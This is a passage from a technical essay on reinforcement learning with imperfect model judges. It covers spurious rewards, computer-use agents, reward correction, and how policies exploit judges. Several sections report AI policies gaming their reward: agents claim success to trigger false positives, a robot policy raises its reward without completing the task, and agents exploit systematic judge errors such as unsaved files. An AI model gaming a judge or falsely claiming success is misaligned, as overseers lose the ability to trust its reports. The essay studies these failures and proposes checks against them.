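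Zhu and Kang's dataset came from *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. The first version of the paper also reported gains of 24.1 points from rewarding wrong answers and 13.8 from rewarding format alone. Random rewards have a J of zero, so according to the theory the model should have learned nothing from them.

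The right answers hidden in the dataset help explain the gain from wrong answers, but not the gain from random rewards, which didn't depend on any answer key. Zhu and Kang's test with random numbers as answers doesn't settle this either, because those numbers stayed fixed, while the random rewards were drawn again each time.

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, which limits how much one update can change a word's probability. If the limit on an increase is 20%, a word with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but a word with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Random rewards then tend to strengthen whatever the model already does most. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this includes reasoning in code, which helps it with mathematics.

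*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of a problem, the model reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards made performance collapse rapidly, as the theory predicts.

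*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examined the model's internal activity and also concluded that training had brought out memorised answers. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, but Llama and OLMo did not. On LiveMathBench, where the paper found no sign of memorisation, accuracy rose only slightly, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random.

Neither explanation is generally accepted. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reviews the conflicting results, including experiments where random rewards made models worse. According to Gupta and Joshi, it finds the clipping effect too small to teach the model anything and reports gains in models outside the Qwen family, which suggests that the gains depend on the strength of the starting model instead.

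Whichever explanation is right, a policy can improve on a benchmark without learning anything from its judge. To show that a judge's verdicts caused an improvement, developers need a comparison run with random verdicts and a test that the model can't have seen.

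## Computer-use agents trained on a judge's verdicts

When a computer-use agent trains by reinforcement learning, each attempt is a session of clicks and typing, and the reward is often a vision-language model's verdict on the screenshots. *ZeroGUI* (Yang, Su and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole loop. GPT-4o writes new tasks from a screenshot and some example tasks, an agent attempts each task 64 times, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B judges every attempt. GRPO then compares the attempts at the same task and gives every step of an attempt the same weight.

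### What the judge sees

The judge receives all the screenshots, since some verdicts depend on comparing the screen before and after an action. It receives nothing the agent wrote, because agents sometimes claim success after failing. The same model judges each run four times, with some randomness in its answers, and the run earns a reward only if all four verdicts are positive.

To test these choices, Yang and colleagues labelled a set of runs by hand, measured several versions of the judge on them, and trained a separate agent with each version. They tested the agents on the web browser, email and video player tasks in OSWorld, a desktop benchmark. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the published precision and recall.

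| What the judge used | Precision | Successes accepted | False positives per 100 real successes | Trained agent's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All screenshots and the agent's statements | 44.3% | 74.5% | 94 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 61.7% | 53 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, four votes | 61.5% | 51.1% | 32 | 27.2% |

A judge that saw only the last screenshot had a precision of 47.5% and accepted 40.4% of successes, and the agent trained on its verdicts also did poorly.

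In the table, the trained agents improve as precision rises, even though the judge misses more successes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns more from a positive reward than from a negative one, so false positives distort learning more than false negatives do. Youden's index would probably have ranked the judges in the opposite order. If 20% of the labelled runs were successes, roughly this agent's success rate on OSWorld, the index would be 0.51 with the agent's statements, 0.48 without them and 0.43 with voting.

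GRPO's division by the standard deviation explains a little of this, because it favours judges that give fewer rewards. A better explanation may be that an agent can learn to claim success more often if such claims cause false positives. Withholding the agent's statements from the judge stops those claims from earning rewards. But the differences between the agents are small. On the full benchmark, repeated tests of a single agent varied by about one point, so chance may account for part of a 1.6-point gap.

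Showing a judge more screenshots can also make its verdicts less accurate. Wan and colleagues tested a judge based on Qwen3-VL-8B on 123 runs in which a single screenshot settled the outcome. The judge always saw that screenshot, but its precision fell from 56% to 45% as they added others from the same run. Adding meaningless images of the same size did not have this effect, so the competing content caused the drop rather than the length of the input. ZeroGUI's test sessions lasted at most 15 steps, which probably limited the problem.

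### What four votes can remove

Compared with a single verdict, voting removed about 40% of the false positives and 17% of the correct acceptances. The judge accepted 61.7% of successes with a single verdict. If its verdicts on a run were independent, four in a row would be positive for only 14% of successes (0.617⁴), but the actual figure was 51%. The judge therefore mostly repeats its verdict on a given run, and voting removes only the runs on which its verdicts differ.

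Using several different models as judges may not remove the repeated errors either. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which studied language models trained on a judge's verdicts, found that combining judges doesn't remove the errors they share. The errors that generalised in that study were false negatives with a pattern, so the trained model refused where the judges had shared a doubt. Making any judge stricter carries this risk. Random false negatives mostly waste time, but a judge that always rejects one kind of task may train the agent not to attempt it.

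### What ZeroGUI's agents gained and lost

UI-TARS-7B, the stronger of two agents, improved from 17.7% to 20.2% on OSWorld, and the weaker one, Aguvis-7B, improved from 3.0% to 4.9%. Part of the gain came from a second stage in which the agents practised on the test tasks, with rewards from the judge instead of the benchmark's scripts. After training on generated tasks alone, UI-TARS reached 18.2%, a gain of 0.5 points, which is within the noise.

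That small total change combines a larger gain on feasible tasks with a larger loss on impossible ones. OSWorld has 339 feasible tasks and 30 that are impossible by design, where the right response is to report failure. Training on generated tasks raised the success rate on feasible tasks from 11.3% to 14.7%. The published rates imply that the same training cut correct refusals of impossible tasks from about 90% to 58%, and that they recovered only to 70% after the second stage.

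Yang and colleagues offer two possible causes. The judge may know too little about particular programs to recognise an impossible request, and false positives may make the agent overconfident. Both are plausible, since even the much newer GPT-5.6-Sol often failed to notice that a subgoal was impossible. Adding impossible tasks to the training set raised the share of impossible tasks that the agent handled correctly in the three everyday programs from 22.1% to 41.3%.

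### Correcting the reward for known error rates

Another approach keeps the imperfect judge and adjusts the reward for its errors. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, start from the judge's average verdict. A failed run earns FPR on average, where FPR is the false positive rate, and a successful one earns FPR + J. Subtracting FPR and dividing by J therefore gives a reward that is right on average:

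corrected reward = (verdict − FPR) / J.

Suppose the judge accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, so J is 0.7. An accepted run gets a reward of (1 − 0.1)/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected run gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Successes average 1 (0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14) and failures average 0 (0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14), just as they would with a perfect judge.

Sumyk and Kosovan wrote 60 tasks for each of 42 applications on macOS, Windows and Linux. They used a third of these tasks to measure the judge's error rates on each operating system, and trained on the rest plus tasks from three other collections. The judge, Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the instruction and the final screenshot. The researchers trained UI-TARS with PPO. In PPO, a second network, the critic, predicts the reward, and the model being trained learns from the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. The table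 shows success rates on three desktop benchmarks.

| | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent for all systems, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent for all systems, corrected | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| One agent per system, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| One agent per system, corrected | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

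Training on raw verdicts improved the agents in every case, although according to the paper's conclusion, it slightly reduced performance on OSWorld. The corrected reward did better in all six comparisons, by 5.1 points on average with separate agents and 1.6 points with a shared one.

### Why the correction should change very little

If the error rates are constant, the correction subtracts the same number from every verdict and divides the result by another fixed number. This keeps policies in the same order of average reward, so the best policy stays the same. The correction also adds no information about individual runs. A failure that the judge accepted still gets the same reward as an accepted success, which is now 1.29 instead of 1.

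GRPO would cancel the correction completely, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scaling. If the judge accepts two attempts in a group of eight, the accepted attempts get a weight of +1.73 and the rejected ones −0.58, whether or not the reward is corrected. Wan and colleagues make the same point about offsets in their own reward. PPO does not cancel the correction exactly, but Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that shifting and rescaling rewards makes no difference to such methods in expectation.

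The discount creates a small exception. Sumyk and Kosovan multiply the reward by γ^T, where T is the number of steps and γ is usually slightly below 1. A rejected run gets a raw reward of zero however long it lasts, but the corrected penalty of −0.14 shrinks with each extra step. An agent that is likely to fail therefore has a slight incentive to take more steps, which would change the best policy for the worse.

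The gain does not seem to come from differences between the operating systems. When one agent learns all three, the correction multiplies rewards by a different factor on each system, giving most weight to the one where the judge is least informative. This might help if that system needs more training, but then the shared agent should benefit most, and an agent trained on a single system should gain nothing. Instead, the two largest gains, 5.4 and 8.5 points, went to separate agents for macOS and Windows.

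Optimisation effects fit this pattern better. With a J of 0.7, the corrected rewards are 1.43 times as far apart as the raw ones, which can act like a higher learning rate unless the software rescales them. Early in training, when the critic may still predict zero, a rejected run with a raw reward of zero has no effect on the policy, while a corrected reward of −0.14 makes the run's actions less likely. Shifting and scaling the raw verdicts by similar but arbitrary amounts would test this explanation. If the agent did just as well, the benefit did not come from measuring the judge's errors.

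Chance could explain the smaller gains. Sumyk and Kosovan report no repeated training runs. In Wan and colleagues' similar experiments, scores from repeated runs had a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, which implies about 2.8 points for the difference between two single runs. The gains of 1.4 to 2.0 points are smaller than that, but the gain of 8.5 points is about three times as large. The six comparisons also come from only four pairs of training runs, because the shared agents took all three tests. If the correction made no difference, all four pairs would still favour it about one time in 16. So the larger gains may be real, but they are not good evidence that the agents benefited from accurate error rates.

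### Corrections after normalisation

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) develops two corrections for verifier errors in training language models to answer questions. The "backward" correction uses both error rates, as Sumyk and Kosovan's does, and becomes unstable when J is small. The "forward" correction needs only the false negative rate. During training, a small model rechecks about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejected, which keeps the estimate of that rate up to date.

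Gupta and Joshi explain that these corrections come after GRPO's normalisation, which would cancel them if they came first. Even then, adding the same constant to every attempt's weight does not change the average update, because a policy cannot make all its possible answers more likely at once. Multiplying every weight by a constant changes only the size of the step. Any benefit from a correction that is the same for every answer must therefore come from how training behaves with limited samples.

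Such benefits may be large. When Cai and colleagues made the checker reject right answers in certain formats, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary checkers, it added 1.2 to 2.8 points. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, a related method that estimates how often rewards flip, raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points. These results make an optimisation effect in Sumyk and Kosovan's experiments more plausible, but they don't show that the same correction would work for desktop agents.

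Cai and colleagues' second look would also be harder to use there. Rule-based checkers' errors are mostly rejections of right answers, so rechecking rejections finds most of them. A judge of desktop sessions also accepts many failures, so the runs it accepted would need rechecking too. Neither Cai and colleagues nor *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports results against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. Constant error rates can't describe such false positives, because two attempts at the same task then have different chances of an undeserved reward.

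### A rising reward for a task the robot never completed

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* gives an example of reward exploitation from robot manipulation rather than computer use. A simulated arm had to place a nut on a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B judged the task after every time step, and the policy trained only on those verdicts. Over five training runs, the judge's reward rose, but the arm never completed the task.

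On demonstrations of correct play, the judge accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was in place and only 0.6% of those that ended afterwards, so its J was slightly negative. At a false positive rate of 5.3%, an untrained policy would collect about five undeserved rewards in a 100-step attempt, and completing the task would add almost nothing. The policy therefore had no better source of reward than false positives, even though they were rare.

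The proposed repair, Demo2Reward, has a second model rewrite the judge's instruction before training begins. It needs only a few demonstrations, three for each simulated task, in which a person or program has marked when the task is complete. Demo2Reward cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive time steps, so a demonstration of 80 steps yields 80 clips with known answers. For each rewrite, the second model receives one labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that the judge got wrong. The new version replaces the old one if it has a higher score on

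TNR + 0.01 × TPR,

where TNR is the share of incomplete clips that the judge rejects and TPR the share of complete clips that it accepts. Each search tries 100 rewrites, and Demo2Reward keeps the best result of ten searches.

| Task | False positives before | False positives after | Successes accepted before | Successes accepted after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put a can in its container | 26.1% | 0% | 100% | 68.8% |
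| Place a nut on a peg | 5.3% | 0% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| Fit a square nut on a square peg | 1.4% | 0% | 33.3% | 6.7% |

The score explains the last row. Removing false positives from 1.4% of the incomplete clips adds 0.014 to it, while accepting 26.6% fewer of the complete ones subtracts less than 0.003. J fell from 0.32 to 0.07, yet the policy learned better with the new instruction. This may be partly because the main experiments used one verdict at the end of each attempt, and error rates on clips from all stages of a demonstration may differ from those on final states.

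The new instructions describe what success looks like. The judge had often given a reward while the arm was still picking up the can. The rewritten instruction requires that the can sit fully inside a compartment and that the gripper has let go and stopped moving. One new instruction calls a blue stick red, apparently because that matched the judge model's reading of the images. Such an instruction may fail under a different camera or lighting, and the researchers warn of this kind of overfitting.

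Training with the repaired judge raised success rates by up to 40% in the MetaWorld simulator. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, the policy trained with the repaired judge did as well as one trained with a check of the gripper's position. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than that of a policy trained with the original judge. Training with the 8B version of RoboReward, a model trained to score robot runs, produced no useful policy in MetaWorld, perhaps because RoboReward's training data came from real robots.

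However, the clips come only from successful demonstrations, so they show unfinished tasks but not the failures that a new policy might produce. Demo2Reward also fixes the instruction before training, so it can't revise it if the policy later finds a new way to earn an undeserved reward.

### Why measured error rates go out of date

When a policy learns to exploit a judge's systematic error, the judge's false positive rate rises above the rate measured before training. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successes, every failed run that ends with a note typed but not saved, and 5% of other failures. If such runs make up 5% of failures before training, the false positive rate is about 10%. If they later make up half of failures, the rate is about 53%, and a reward corrected with the original rates averages 0.61 for failures instead of zero. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that a changing policy can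 bias their correction in this way.

Wan and colleagues measured such a change during training. They trained agents on OSWorld with three model judges and, for comparison, with the benchmark's scripts. Both the judge and the scripts gave a verdict on every training run. CUAJudge looks at many screenshots in one request, and OS-Themis combines the work of several model calls. SeekJudge, the researchers' own system, reads a written timeline and inspects individual screenshots when it needs more detail. The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-8B over 75 training steps, in percentage points except for the last column.

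| Source of reward | Rise in its own pass rate | Rise in the scripts' pass rate | Own rate minus scripts', start | Own rate minus scripts', end | Success on test tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripts | 16.0 | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 30.2% |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 | 9.5 | +8.2 | +12.4 | 31.6% |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 | 5.0 | −16.9 | −13.9 | 25.6% |
| CUAJudge | 30.1 | 5.1 | −7.4 | +17.7 | 25.1% |

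At the start, CUAJudge passed fewer runs than the scripts did, so a check then would have found it too strict. By the end, it passed far more, and at least 17.7% of all runs must have passed according to CUAJudge but failed according to the scripts. If about half the runs failed according to the scripts, which is close to the average during training, CUAJudge's false positive rate had reached at least a third.

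The scripts may be wrong in some of these disagreements. On another set of runs, a person rechecked 71 disagreements between the scripts and a stronger judge, and sided with the judge in 48. But script errors don't easily explain why the gap grew by 25 points, unless the agent increasingly found valid solutions that the scripts did not recognise.

OS-Themis showed little sign of being exploited, but the agent trained on its verdicts did hardly better on the test tasks than the one trained on CUAJudge's. So resisting exploitation is not enough if a judge misses too many successes. The agent trained with SeekJudge did slightly better than the one trained on scripts, and the average over two agents was 3.3 points higher. SeekJudge's graded scores and ratings of individual steps may have helped, but each agent trained on only 12 to 24 tasks.

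Judges can also miss more errors as policies become more capable. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge without access to reference answers that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a strong one. Stronger models presumably make more convincing mistakes. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) trained policies against fixed judges and found that, within a model family, policies exploited weaker judges faster. Policy size had mixed effects.

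An obvious response is to retrain the judge on the current policy's runs. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes a system, WebRL, that does this, but still lists the robustness of judges under prolonged training as an open problem. A judge retrained on known exploits can also be vulnerable to new ones. In one case covered by Gupta and Joshi, researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for words and symbols that made it accept wrong answers, then trained it to reject them. This prevented all eight collapses caused by false positives, but a new search found other words and symbols that still worked 9% to 31% of the time.

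### What human checks would have to measure

People would have to check runs from the current policy, and a single agreement figure from before training is not enough. For example, in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used three model judges to filter training data for computer-use agents. The judges agreed with people 89% to 91% of the time in a validation study. This agreement is good, but it doesn't show how many of the errors were false positives and how many were false negatives, or whether the errors change with the policy.

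Agreement on a small sample can also be misleading if developers adjusted the judge to fit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until the judge matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched them only 51.9% of the time. People should therefore check the judge's labels on runs that weren't used to tune it.

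The sample has to include rejected runs as well as accepted ones. Checking only accepted runs measures precision, which can rise while the judge gets worse. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of successful runs throughout training, while its false positive rate doubles from 10% to 20% and the policy's success rate rises from 20% to 50%. Precision rises from 67% to 80% because fewer runs fail, but J falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

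To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 20%, each check would need about 200 labelled failed runs. People should label the runs before they see the judge's verdict, because annotators changed about one in six of their judgments after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning.

An overall rate can still hide the most important error, so checkers would need to record what happened in each false positive, such as an unsaved file or a false claim of success, and see whether that behaviour has become more common since the last check. They should also compare attempts at the same task, because GRPO learns from those comparisons. A judge can have a good overall J by accepting attempts at easy tasks and rejecting attempts at hard ones, even if its verdicts don't distinguish better from worse attempts at the same task.

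Occasional correct rewards are unlikely to undo an exploit on their own. Gupta and Joshi report on experiments that alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker every ten steps made plateaus temporary instead of lasting, but preventing a collapse required using it every two steps, and the policy still produced the pattern that triggered the error. People can't judge desktop sessions at that rate. Their checks are more useful for deciding when to stop training, repair the judge and return to a policy from before the exploit spread.
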